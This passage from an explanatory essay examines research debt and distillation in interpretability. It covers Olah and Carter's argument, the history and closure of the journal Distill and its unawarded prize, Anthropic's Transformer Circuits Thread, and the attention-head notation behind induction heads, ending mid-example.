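# Research debt and distillation as recognized contributions in interpretability

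## What research debt is, and why explanation might count as research

Research debt is the accumulated difficulty of understanding a field whose researchers left its ideas badly explained, undigested or badly named. Distillation reduces that debt by reworking existing research so that other people can understand and use it more easily. It is unrelated to "knowledge distillation", which means training a small AI model on a large one's outputs. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) set out both terms and argued that research communities should treat distillation as research and support the people who do it. Chris Olah, who wrote most of the essay, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

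Interpretability is a good test of their argument because the field is young, its central terms are unsettled, and Olah helped coin several of them.

### The vocabulary of interpretability

A neural network is a long calculation. People design its structure, and training sets the numbers it uses. The designers know how the network learns but not what it has learned. The calculation runs in layers, each made of many small units called neurons. For a given input, such as a photograph or a sentence, each neuron outputs one number, called its activation.

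Early researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron for the color blue. Its activation is large whenever the word "blue" comes up and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand can shift the model's output toward or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to more than one thing, and researchers call these polysemantic. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

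Much of the field therefore moved from neurons to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In practice, researchers usually look for directions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide for lay readers, gives a toy example with three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 over many contexts involving cats. The line from zero to the point (0.8, 0, 0.35) is a candidate "cat direction", although no single neuron means "cat".

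A circuit is a small set of connected parts within a model that together carry out an identifiable computation behind one behavior. A standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (components that move information from one position in a text to another) together let a language model detect a pattern in its prompt and continue it.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behavior in terms of its internal parts and computations, though researchers dispute the boundaries of the term. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the historical aim of the team at the AI company Anthropic as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team has turned toward shorter-term safety work. The older aim especially depends on good concepts,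 because the definition of a "feature" determines what researchers look for. Barez and colleagues deliberately leave open what mathematical form features take.

### Olah and Carter's argument

The essay appeared in Distill, a new online journal that Olah had helped found. It compares learning a research field to climbing a mountain that grows taller as each generation struggles to the top and adds a few stones. Olah and Carter treat most of this climb as debt, though researchers tend to see it as a rite of passage. The analogy is to technical debt, which programmers accumulate when they write software quickly and put off cleaning it up.

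Olah and Carter distinguish four forms of research debt. Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation, so every reader has to struggle to understand it. Undigested ideas are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies and language for them. Bad abstractions and notation persist because a field gets stuck with its first formalism; the essay's examples are the convention that makes an object with extra electrons negative, and pi, which some people would replace with 2π. Noise means there are too many papers for anyone to filter or summarize easily, and Olah and Carter think experts mostly experience research debt this way. The same list heads the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, where AI safety researchers collect work of this kind.

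Each case lacks interpretive labor, the effort of getting an idea across, which the explainer and audience share. The more of this work the explainer does, the less is left for the reader. When one person explains to many, the explainer does their part only once, but every reader has to make the effort to understand. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers at the time, so saving each of them one second saved nearly 30 hours in total. For a group of N researchers who want to understand one another, Olah and Carter estimate each person's effort to be on the order of a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own idea and b is the effort of understanding someone else's.

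Suppose each of N researchers writes up one idea and reads everyone else's. In this invented example, a quick write-up takes 10 hours to write and 3 hours to read, while a careful one takes 40 hours to write and 1.5 hours to read. If everyone writes quickly, each person spends 10 + 3(N − 1) hours; if everyone writes carefully, each spends 40 + 1.5(N − 1). Writing carefully takes less time overall when 1.5(N − 1) is more than 30, which means N is more than 21.

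| Researchers (N) | Hours each, quick write-ups | Hours each, careful write-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 40 | 55 |
| 21 | 70 | 70 |
| 51 | 160 | 115 |
| 101 | 310 | 190 |

If everyone in the group of 101 writes carefully, each person saves 120 hours. But each careful write-up takes its author 30 extra hours, and only the 100 readers benefit, saving 150 hours in total. Whatever the others do, each author is 30 hours better off writing quickly, so without some outside reward everyone can stay at 310 hours each. On these numbers, careful writing also takes more time than it saves if a paper has fewer than 20 real readers.

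The same arithmetic limits how large a field can grow before it splits. Researchers with 310 hours to spend can keep up with 100 colleagues who write quickly, or with 180 who write carefully. Beyond that they specialize, which Olah and Carter describe as a defense mechanism.

The case for calling distillation research, and not only a way to save time, is that a good explanation often transforms the idea. Olah and Carter treat notation, abstractions and diagrams as a user interface for ideas, which people use both to learn and to think. A researcher who cannot explain an idea well may not yet understand it well. Refining the idea can take as much effort and insight as discovering it did. A field therefore cannot hand the job to less skilled writers. It also cannot rely on one textbook author, since no single person has the energy to polish every idea from scratch.

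According to Olah and Carter, almost nobody was distilling research in 2017. They thought perverse incentives, such as wanting one's work to look difficult, were a minor cause, and that most good researchers didn't find distillation worth taking time away from new results. People who did want to distill had no career path, nowhere to learn and few role models. Olah and Carter thought the underlying problem was that colleagues did not regard the work as a real contribution. They drew on their own experience and offered no survey or hiring data. Olah had received a lot of informal support, but they considered such support too unreliable to build a career on.

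Lucy Keer, who had wanted to leave academia after finishing a physics thesis, recognized the description. In Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled*, a June 2017 blog post, Keer wrote that distillers return to the same material repeatedly because they want to understand it, and soon disappear from places that reward only the race to the top. Keer also went beyond the essay by suggesting that revisiting known material can lead to original research. Eight years later, in *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) judged that the production of explanations still had not kept up with the production of knowledge.

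### Two precedents

The argument was not new in 2017, and the essay cites two earlier versions of it from neighboring fields.

The geometer William Thurston wrote *On proof and progress in mathematics* in 1993 in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had warned against speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston often forget he was defending himself. He argues that mathematicians produce human understanding rather than theorems, and that theorems count as progress only so far as they help people think. A community that rewards people mainly with "theorem-credits" therefore undervalues much of the work that sustains it. He compares this way of giving credit to judging a soccer team only by who scored.

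Thurston also gives an example of an explanation changing what it explains. Mathematicians once had to describe a certain kind of space by a long formula about solving equations locally and checking ten determinants, until someone called it a manifold. He allows that experts may have learned nothing new from the word, but says it made the insight far easier to pass on.

His main evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations (a topic in geometry) and wrote them up in the conventional, hard-to-read style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and mathematicians were advising students to avoid it, although plenty of approachable questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead spent his time on the background ideas and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove. He sent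 out lecture notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and many researchers entered the field.

This is one man's recollection of two fields, and Thurston himself says the first collapsed also because he was proving theorems so fast that others saw no credit left to win. In the second field he both explained more and left more theorems for other people, so the comparison can't be used to tell how much the explanation helped on its own.

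Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded by Thurston, though in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* they granted that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate. They thought the understanding he described was the kind a teacher wants to give students, and that he had avoided the issue of whether the written record is reliable. Much of the disagreement over distillation is about whether explanation is teaching or research. If it only passes on what a field already knows, it is teaching, which universities fund in other ways. To count it as research, Olah and Carter need the stronger claim that explanation changes what the field knows.

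The other precedent is closer to interpretability because it comes from computer science, where researchers compete mainly for places at conferences. In March 2008, ten theoretical computer scientists, including Richard Karp and Shafi Goldwasser, objected in *On evaluating conceptual contributions* (Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues, 2008) that program committees gave little weight to conceptual work and held technical simplicity against a paper. By "conceptual" they meant work that can be explained briefly, with little notation, and still changes how people see a subject. Examples include a new way of modeling a familiar object and a connection between two known ones.

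They also explained that referees miss such work because people who have absorbed a conceptual advance find it obvious and forget that they once did not. The signatories suggested asking any referee who calls an advance obvious, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

Aaronson's *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, the blog post that carried the text, drew over a hundred comments. The mathematician Gil Kalai saw no evidence of a real problem and doubted that general rules would help committees. Henry Cohn suspected that when experts call an idea obvious, they usually mean that it was already circulating; he found the complaint about simplicity more convincing. A commenter named Piotr suggested that committees could favor technical papers without being prejudiced. On this account, a referee can easily see what a technical paper has achieved, while the value of a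 conceptual paper is still uncertain, and committees would naturally choose the safer papers when submissions soared but acceptances stayed flat.

Paul Beame's comment bears most directly on distillation. In his experience of committees, a new approach that re-proved known results or connected two subjects often got too little credit, and authors and committees looked for a small numerical improvement to justify accepting it. Greg Kuperberg proposed giving more reward to "janitorial papers" that clean up a mess in a field, many of which had proved influential for a long time. The statement itself is narrower, because its signatories were defending new ideas that happen to be simple. A clear account of somebody else's idea would still have needed a separate defense.

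### Two objections

The effort of working through a hard paper may not be wasted, because a student has to rebuild its reasoning and may gain a skill that a clearer text would not have taught. Thurston's experience gives this some support. He learned much of his mathematics alone, built private mental models as he went, and considered this a big advantage in his later thinking.

His essay also contains most of the reply. Thurston lists seven ways to understand the derivative, which every calculus course explains, and remembers working hard to digest each one and reconcile it with the others. Readers of a good explanation still have to do that work, but they don't have to guess what the author meant. The foliations episode suggests that such guessing drives people away more than it trains them. Even admirers of his later notes reported spending three weeks of a seminar on the details of one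 section, and asked for more explanation. The objection still partly applies to people learning to do research, for whom rederiving a result is practice. Neither Thurston nor Olah and Carter tested what readers could do after reading easy and hard texts.

A greater danger for interpretability is that a tidy explanation spreads faster than a muddled one whether or not it is right. Once a field has adopted the explanation's vocabulary, people may stop checking the claim itself. The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues insist that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, not an established fact. Astral Codex Ten gives lay readers a firmer version, saying that researchers looked for neurons that matched single concepts and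 quickly learned that nothing like that existed.

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had taken part in the early studies, argued that the field had misread its main evidence. Much of that evidence came from an image model, and Cammarata now blames the model's architecture and weak tools for making its neurons seem hard to interpret. With ordinary later improvements to the design, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the first studies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied language models at Anthropic and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They looked at what neurons add to the output, so a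 neuron may still fire on unrelated inputs. If this work holds up, the old view that neurons are hard to interpret misdirected a lot of research. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, say it led much of the field to study learned features in place of neurons.

Obscure writing would not have prevented this. Thurston noticed that newcomers take written formalism more literally than the people who wrote it, so a badly explained idea can also go unquestioned. He wanted proofs to be as clear and simple as possible so that any weakness would be easy to detect. Early interpretability work did leave specific examples, such as the cat-and-car neuron, for Cammarata to re-examine. But someone has to do that, and it is janitorial work in Kuperberg's sense, with the same uncertain reward. Jaffe and Quinn's demand for "truth in advertising" seems right for distillers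 too, so an explainer that makes a conjecture easy to understand should make it just as clear that it is a conjecture.

### Signs of recognition

Thurston listed grades, letters of recommendation, hiring, promotion, referees' reports, invitations to speak, and prizes as occasions when academics judge one another. Four signs are enough to assess whether explanatory work is recognized in interpretability. The first is whether refereed venues publish it on the same footing as new results. The second is whether later authors cite it, although a citation may credit an idea or merely point beginners to some reading. The third is whether it wins prizes given for exposition itself. The fourth is whether it leads to jobs and grants. This is the hardest test, because the 2017 complaint was about careers, and an employer who pays for distillation gives up something else to get it.

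The uptake of concepts shows in the terms, notation and distinctions that researchers go on to use in their own experiments. It measures influence rather than the credit measured by publication, citation, prizes and jobs, and work can have one without the other. If the signatories of 2008 were right about obviousness, the most successful explanations are the ones whose authors are easiest to forget, because people who have absorbed them believe they already knew the ideas.

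## The journal Distill and its prize, 2017 to 2021

Distill was an online machine learning journal that published explanations alongside new research. Olah and Carter, who both worked at the AI research group Google Brain, launched it in March 2017 with backing from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Its editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021.

Carter and Olah (2017) wrote in *Distill*, the journal's launch announcement, that machine learning had many journals and conferences but none devoted to explanations and interactive diagrams. They blamed this gap for the lack of recognition they had complained of in *Research Debt*. The journal tested their expectation that institutions would start counting such work, and more researchers would start producing it, if a refereed journal published it. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, described the practical steps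 in a post also called *Distill*. The journal had a serial number and registered its articles with CrossRef, which issues permanent identifiers for papers. Its articles would also appear in Google Scholar, along with other researchers' citations of them.

Olah, who blogged as colah (2017), also had a personal reason for wanting a journal. Olah's explanations of neural networks had been read more than two million times, and some university courses used them. Most took between 50 and 200 hours to write. Even so, Olah worried that explaining other people's discoveries was secondary to research, and often felt the work was illegitimate. Good jobs existed for excellent distillers, but the routes to them were unofficial and hard to see from outside. A personal blog also gives most of the credit to its owner, so it suits joint work poorly. A journal could list all the authors at the top, as an ordinary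 paper does.

### How the journal worked

A Distill article was a web page, often with interactive diagrams. The journal's submission guide lists exposition as an article type alongside research, commentary, and resources such as datasets. Exposition included reviews, tutorials, and any other synthesis of existing work. Every article had to advance the research community's discussion, but a new perspective on known results was enough. Paul Beame had complained in 2008 that conference committees undervalued such perspectives.

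Distill reviewed articles on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Authors put their article in a repository, a project folder that keeps every past version, and reviewers posted their criticisms there. When the editors published the article, they made the repository public, including the reviews. Readers could then raise further problems, and if the authors left a serious one unanswered, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

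Authors often needed more than 100 hours for an article. The journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, says that researchers with unusual work often get credit only by writing a "proxy paper" about it, which means doing the job twice. Distill's articles were meant to be the primary publication, and the editors refused anything substantially similar to a paper published elsewhere. An author whose department did not recognize the journal therefore had no conventional paper to present for credit instead.

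Few researchers could design interactive diagrams, so the editors helped by redrawing figures, improving the writing and suggesting new structures. The same editors later decided whether to accept the article. They were volunteers with full-time research jobs.

The editors thought this work could change the ideas themselves, and their best example is Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*. Momentum is a training method in which each adjustment to a network carries over some of the previous ones. Specialists understand it through mathematics (the spectrum of eigenvalues) and through intuitions they seldom write down. Goh turned both into an interactive diagram. According to the editors' first annual report, Distill (2018), Goh found gaps in the thinking behind the diagram while building it, because momentum turned out to flatten the spectrum in surprising ways. This is a single case that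 the editors picked, but it is the kind Olah and Carter needed to support their claim that explanation is research.

### The interpretability articles

Interpretability was the journal's largest subject. Of the 30 articles Distill lists, not counting editorial notices, about ten concern what happens inside neural networks, and Olah co-wrote seven of those. *Feature Visualization* showed how image networks build up their understanding of a picture. *Activation Atlas* turned millions of activations from an image classifier into a map that readers could explore. The Circuits thread, a series of linked articles published from March 2020 to April 2021, described an attempt to reverse engineer one image network in detail. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reported neurons similar to some in the human brain.

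Most of this was new research written unusually well. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came closer to distillation, since it combined techniques that researchers usually studied separately and showed what they could do together. An article by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee also came closer. It examined an existing method for tracing a network's output back to its input, and showed how the choice of one setting changes the interpretation. But Distill's most purely explanatory articles covered other parts of machine learning, such as momentum, Gaussian processes and t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. For interpretability, then, the journal was mainly a test of whether results in an unfamiliar format would count as contributions. It provides less evidence about how the field would treat a researcher who only explains other people's results.

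### Readers, citations and editing hours

In August 2018 the editors reported that Distill had published 12 papers, with an average of 23 citations each. By that measure it would have ranked in the top 2 percent of journals in a standard index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only work that people cite. The total was also only about 276 citations, and two or three popular papers could account for most of them.

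Distill had attracted over a million readers and 2.9 million page views. Some articles linked to notebooks, pages where readers could rerun and alter an article's code without installing anything. More than 6,000 people had opened one. They were only about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles with notebooks, but that is a large number of people to be running a paper's code.

According to the same report, mentoring could take an editor 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors had far more work than they could handle, and some authors had waited a long time for indecisive reviews.

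The reasoning of *Research Debt* suggests that those hours are few compared with the time they can save readers. Suppose an article takes 100 hours to write and 80 to edit, or 648,000 seconds in total. A million readers spread over 12 papers is roughly 83,000 per paper, so the article saves as much time as it took if it saves each reader about eight seconds. But the editors had to find the time for work that benefited the readers.

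They responded by dropping the mentoring policy and considering only complete submissions, which they judged as they stood. They also planned to recruit more editors, publish more short articles and expand slowly into other disciplines. Output still stayed low. ML Anthology's *Distill 2019* lists eight papers for the following year.

### The prize

The founders set up a prize alongside the journal for clear explanation in machine learning. Distill's prize page lists a $125,000 endowment and expected awards of $10,000 each, so the endowment would have paid for twelve. The page also gives a yearly schedule starting in 2018, with decisions by the end of February. Work did not have to appear in Distill to win, and the prize was legally separate from the journal.

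Olah pledged $25,000. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, gave the same amount and agreed to run the prize. The rest came from DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google. Open Philanthropy explained in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* that it wanted a research culture that understands its systems deeply, and contact with researchers who think clearly. Better interpretability was a possible benefit but not a major reason for the grant. The staff estimated a 10 percent chance that the prize would not go ahead without their money.

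By August 2018 the prize had received 59 submissions, but none had won. Several submissions were lecture series many hours long, which the editors had not expected and had no good way to evaluate. They also admitted to perfectionism and set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018.

There is no sign that anyone won the prize. The prize page lists no winner, the journal's home page still advertises $10,000 prizes, and the editors did not mention the prize when they closed the journal. It may have been awarded without an announcement, but that would have defeated its purpose of giving public recognition.

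The prize failed because there wasn't enough time to judge the entries. Its failure is weak evidence about whether researchers respect explanation, since donors put up the money and 59 entries arrived. A committee can often compare new results by what they prove or how well they perform, but someone has to go through an explanation in full to judge it, preferably someone who can still tell what a newcomer would find confusing.

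### The dispute over editors' own articles

In June 2018 the publishing executive Kent Anderson attacked Distill in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), an article in The Scholarly Kitchen. Anderson counted 26 authors across the ten articles then published, 21 of them Google employees. Twelve of the 26 were editors, although this counts the same people repeatedly, since Olah had co-written six articles and Carter five. Google owned the web domain. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson could find no record of it as a separate legal entity, and the editors had not answered an email asking about it. Anderson found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity journal and advised the editors to separate it from their employer.

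A reply on the education blog Downes.ca called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and argued that Anderson's real objection was that people already took Distill seriously. Both points may be right, but neither shows that the counts are wrong.

According to the journal's own list, Olah or Carter wrote or co-wrote 8 of the 12 papers published by August 2018 and 5 of the 18 entries after that, counting each thread as one entry. The founders became less dominant overall, though not in interpretability.

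When an editor submitted a paper to Distill, they could not take part in its review, and the journal would appoint an outside researcher as acting editor and publish that person's name. In their closing statement, Distill (2021), the editors defended articles by editors as one of the good things about the journal. They argued that few people were interested in both research and interactive explanation, and that those people naturally became both its authors and its editors. They suspected that happy readers who said nothing outnumbered the critics. They had held back several editors' articles that they thought readers would value, only because of how publishing them would look.

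This defends the articles better than it defends the journal. Olah's blog already got good articles to readers. He and Carter wanted a journal so that a hiring committee with no time to read an article could trust that independent people had judged it. Such a committee sees only that the editors are also the authors. The editors seem to have accepted this, since they concluded that a structure that makes a public good look corrupt is probably the wrong one.

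### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, 2021, Distill announced a one-year break that might become indefinite, and it did. Papers already under review could still be published, and the last issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is from September 2021. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, which is unusually frank about the theory behind the journal.

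After four years, the editors no longer believed that publishing in Distill did much to change how institutions treated unusual work. They thought more open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones would not, even if it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal with all the right registrations.

They also no longer thought the lack of a venue was the main obstacle for authors. The bigger obstacles were the effort such an article takes and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it needs. According to Oderinwale's later account, each piece needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer.

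Distill's editors still thought it had been valuable for its mentoring, its free article template, the excellent articles by people involved in it, and the encouragement it gave to authors. None of these requires a journal, and the editors had come to think that being a journal was a hindrance.

Mentoring suffered most because it works best early in a project and between people with similar interests, while editors met each project only at submission, when the foundations were already set, and had a responsibility to everyone who submitted. An editor who had spent weeks championing an author might then have to reject the article. Editors sometimes helped so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been fair for tens of hours of work but would have made them judges of their own papers. Passing the decision to a colleague solved the formal problem, but it also gave critics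 another article by an editor to point to.

The editors also had doubts about journal peer review in general. They were unsure how many errors it catches, and saw little reason to review every paper when most have only a handful of readers. They were more impressed by Distill's discussion articles. In 2019 the journal published six comments on a much-debated paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, along with the authors' replies. In the editors' experience, reviewers put in orders of magnitude more effort when the paper mattered and their comments would count as a scientific contribution.

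By 2021 the editors were burnt out, and reviews had become as slow as those of an ordinary journal. They worried that a half-hearted Distill would waste authors' time, discourage anyone planning something better and give others an unrealistic idea of what volunteers could sustain. They considered handing the journal to others, but felt protective of what they called its quirkiness and preferred to preserve it as it was.

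### Credit and volunteer labor

Distill's closure is weak evidence that academia will not reward explanation. The editors gave their general impression of how institutions behave, without describing any hiring or promotion decisions. Distill's early authors were also a poor test of academic rewards, since a Google employee does not need a university to recognize Distill. Oderinwale argues that platforms like Distill will keep attracting mainly people outside academia until academic incentives change. If few candidates depended on Distill articles for a university job, conservative departments had few occasions to reconsider whether such articles should count.

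The shortage of effort and skill also does not fully replace the original explanation. Researchers regularly spend far more than 100 hours on a conference paper because it counts as a contribution. When they call an explainer too much work, they may mean too much work for the credit it brings. The shortage of skill depends less on rewards. A researcher who cannot design a diagram won't learn quickly just because a department has started to reward it, although steady rewards would give more people a reason to learn.

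The evidence on volunteer labor is much stronger, because the editors were describing their own work. At the 2018 rate of 20 to 80 hours per paper, full mentoring for the eight papers of 2019 would have taken 160 to 640 hours, or four to sixteen weeks of full-time work, not counting rejected submissions. One salaried editor could have done this in part of a year, but it was too much for volunteers to add to their own research year after year. Higher standing would not have helped, and might have exhausted them sooner by attracting more submissions.

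The two problems overlap in the editing. The journal credited authors for explaining things but had no way to credit the editors who taught them how. The editors compared their invisible effort on an early article to writing a short article of their own. That work was itself distillation, but it brought them no publication, citations or pay.

### Self-publication and the Transformer Circuits Thread

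The editors expected most authors to self-publish. They pointed to David Ha and collaborators, who had used the Distill template to give individual papers their own websites, such as the one for *World Models*. Such a website belongs to no particular author or institution, so it keeps the neutrality that Olah had wanted from a journal, but it provides no mentoring or outside review. In 2025 Oderinwale still saw no successor to Distill, and noted that articles made for the web are harder to find because academic search engines favor PDFs from journals. Individuals also struggle to get permanent identifiers, which cost money and need upkeep.

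Anthropic took over much of the journal's role in interpretability. In December 2021, Olah's team there began publishing on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On the front page, the team explains that it would previously have submitted to Distill and is now following Ha's approach. The site is named after the Circuits thread and extends that project from image networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The first paper came out with exercises, informal videos and software tools. In *Transformer Circuits*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, an early reader called the format "interestingly novel" and recommended the videos after watching all of them.

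The site also carries short notes that would never become papers. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This addresses a concern in Distill's 2018 report that high standards were discouraging authors from sharing early results. Some notes explain or discuss existing work. For example, an April 2024 issue includes summaries of other groups' papers and an essay on caloric, a discarded theory of heat that still led to correct results.

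Colleagues now edit one another's work and are credited in the byline. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) name Joshua Batson as their editor in one of these *Circuits Updates*. In May 2026 Harish Kamath edited a note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), and in June Turner edited one by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026). At Distill this exchange of roles would have looked like a conflict of interest. On a company's site nobody expects the editor to be independent, so the editor can help without acting as a judge.

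The drawback is a loss of independence. Anthropic decides what is published, and much of it concerns Anthropic's own models. Outsiders have no open invitation to submit good explanations of other people's ideas, though the team has left room for collaborations with other institutions.

Other researchers cite the site as they would a journal. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the rival company Goodfire, lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" in its references where a journal's name would normally go. This fits the editors' view that open-minded readers don't need a journal to tell them what to take seriously. But the site belongs to a well-known laboratory and mostly reports new results, so citations to it do not show that an unknown author's explainer would be received as well.

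### Paid work for explainers

The people who write and edit the Thread do so as part of their jobs, which removes the problem that wore out Distill's volunteer editors. But recent job postings show little sign that interpretability groups have positions devoted to explanation.

In April 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Circuits Updates* that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on their own team. In April 2026 the team was still hiring research engineers and research scientists but had no openings for managers, according to Anthropic's job notice *Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026). A general notice for research jobs at Anthropic, online in January 2026, says the company greatly values communication skills. Explaining things well therefore helps a candidate get a job that mainly involves doing research.

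Jobs closer to full-time explanation do exist elsewhere in the company. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed vacancies for a communications manager for research and an editorial lead for engineering, both among the communications jobs. Olah and Carter had wanted distillers to work as researchers, whereas a communications job makes explanation a step that follows the research.

Visualization has a firmer place inside research. In May 2026 the Thread published HeadVis, an interactive tool for examining attention heads. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the site, lists it in the same way as the team's findings. People from Distill have also found jobs in the field. Carter and Adam Pearce, who co-wrote Distill's introduction to graph neural networks, both co-wrote a major Anthropic paper from 2025, and Cammarata now works at Goodfire. All three also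 do research, so one cannot tell from their careers where explanatory work alone would have led. In 2017 Olah described good jobs that excellent explainers could get only by unofficial routes, and the vacancies of 2026 still fit that description.

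## Two unifying accounts: the transformer circuits framework and causal abstraction

Most of Distill's interpretability articles reported new findings, so they are weak evidence of how the field treats clearer statements of old ones. Two later papers come closer to restating old findings. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the equations behind language models in a more readable form. Anthropic published it on its own website. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, and restates eleven existing methods in those terms. It went through review at the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

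The transformer circuits framework and causal abstraction each express several separate results in one notation or theory. Olah and Carter counted bad notation as a form of research debt and claimed that replacing it can change what a field understands. One way to check that claim is to look at what each account made easier for researchers.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each token's vector separately.

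Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. They treat it as a channel through which layers communicate, since it does no processing itself. Other researchers often called these vectors "embeddings", but Elhage and colleagues thought that name was misleading because a token's vector often holds information about other tokens too.

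Addition makes the stream easy to analyze. A layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Multiplying a later layer's reading matrix by an earlier layer's writing matrix shows how strongly the two layers connect, even if many others lie between them. The stream must also be crowded, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

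Each attention layer contains several heads. In GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the stream has 768 numbers per token, and each attention layer has 12 heads that work with 64 numbers each. The original transformer paper describes joining the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head. Multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same answer, so each head in a layer works independently and adds its own contribution to the stream.

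An attention head normally computes three vectors of 64 numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the result by its output matrix.

Let V be the 64-by-768 matrix that computes the values and O the 768-by-64 output matrix. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the stream vectors of the tokens, and a₁, a₂ and so on their attention weights. Then

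O(a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + …) = a₁(OV)x₁ + a₂(OV)x₂ + …

The left side is the usual computation and the right side is the rewritten form. They are always equal because the attention weights are ordinary numbers and can move outside the matrix multiplication. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K combine in the same way. The score for tokens x and y is (Qx)·(Ky), which equals xᵀ(QᵀK)y.

An attention head therefore has two separable parts. The QK matrix determines how much each token attends to each earlier token, and the OV matrix determines what information that token receives from them.

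In GPT-2 small, a head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, so it has 589,824 entries. But everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers on the way, so the matrix has a rank of at most 64, and the head can respond to at most 64 independent directions in the stream and write to at most 64. The two smaller matrices, V and O, hold 98,304 numbers between them, and applying them one after the other takes a sixth of the multiplications that the merged matrix would. Elhage and colleagues say that running a model in their form would be "horribly inefficient". The usual notation is useful because it follows the efficient code, but that doesn't make it a good way to think about the head. For instance, the value vectors have no fixed meaning, because multiplying V by an invertible 64-by-64 matrix and O by its inverse would change every value without changing what the head does.

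The equivalence has limits. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied toy models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They also left out layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Their equations can account for this step only up to a scale that varies from token to token. The equations for a head are exact once the attention weights are known, but those for a whole model are exact only for these toy models.

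### Induction heads

In a model with one attention layer, the rewriting expresses the calculation as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to predictions. One path skips the attention heads and predicts the next token from the current one alone, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other path goes through one head and involves three tokens: an earlier one that the head draws on, the current one, and the one it makes more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of a head's effects on predictions has around 2.5 billion entries, so understanding the equations is not enough to keep the whole model in mind.

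The form of the equations also predicts a particular kind of mistake. The QK part depends on the earlier and current tokens, and the OV part depends on the earlier and next tokens, but no part depends on all three. Suppose one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Both "in" and "at" must then attend strongly to "keep", and "keep" must make both "mind" and "bay" more likely, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models. The errors would look random to someone who saw only the model's outputs, and the usual notation gives little reason to expect them.

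In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written to the residual stream. The main result in the small models was the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The name has appeared once, and the text has now reached a second "D".

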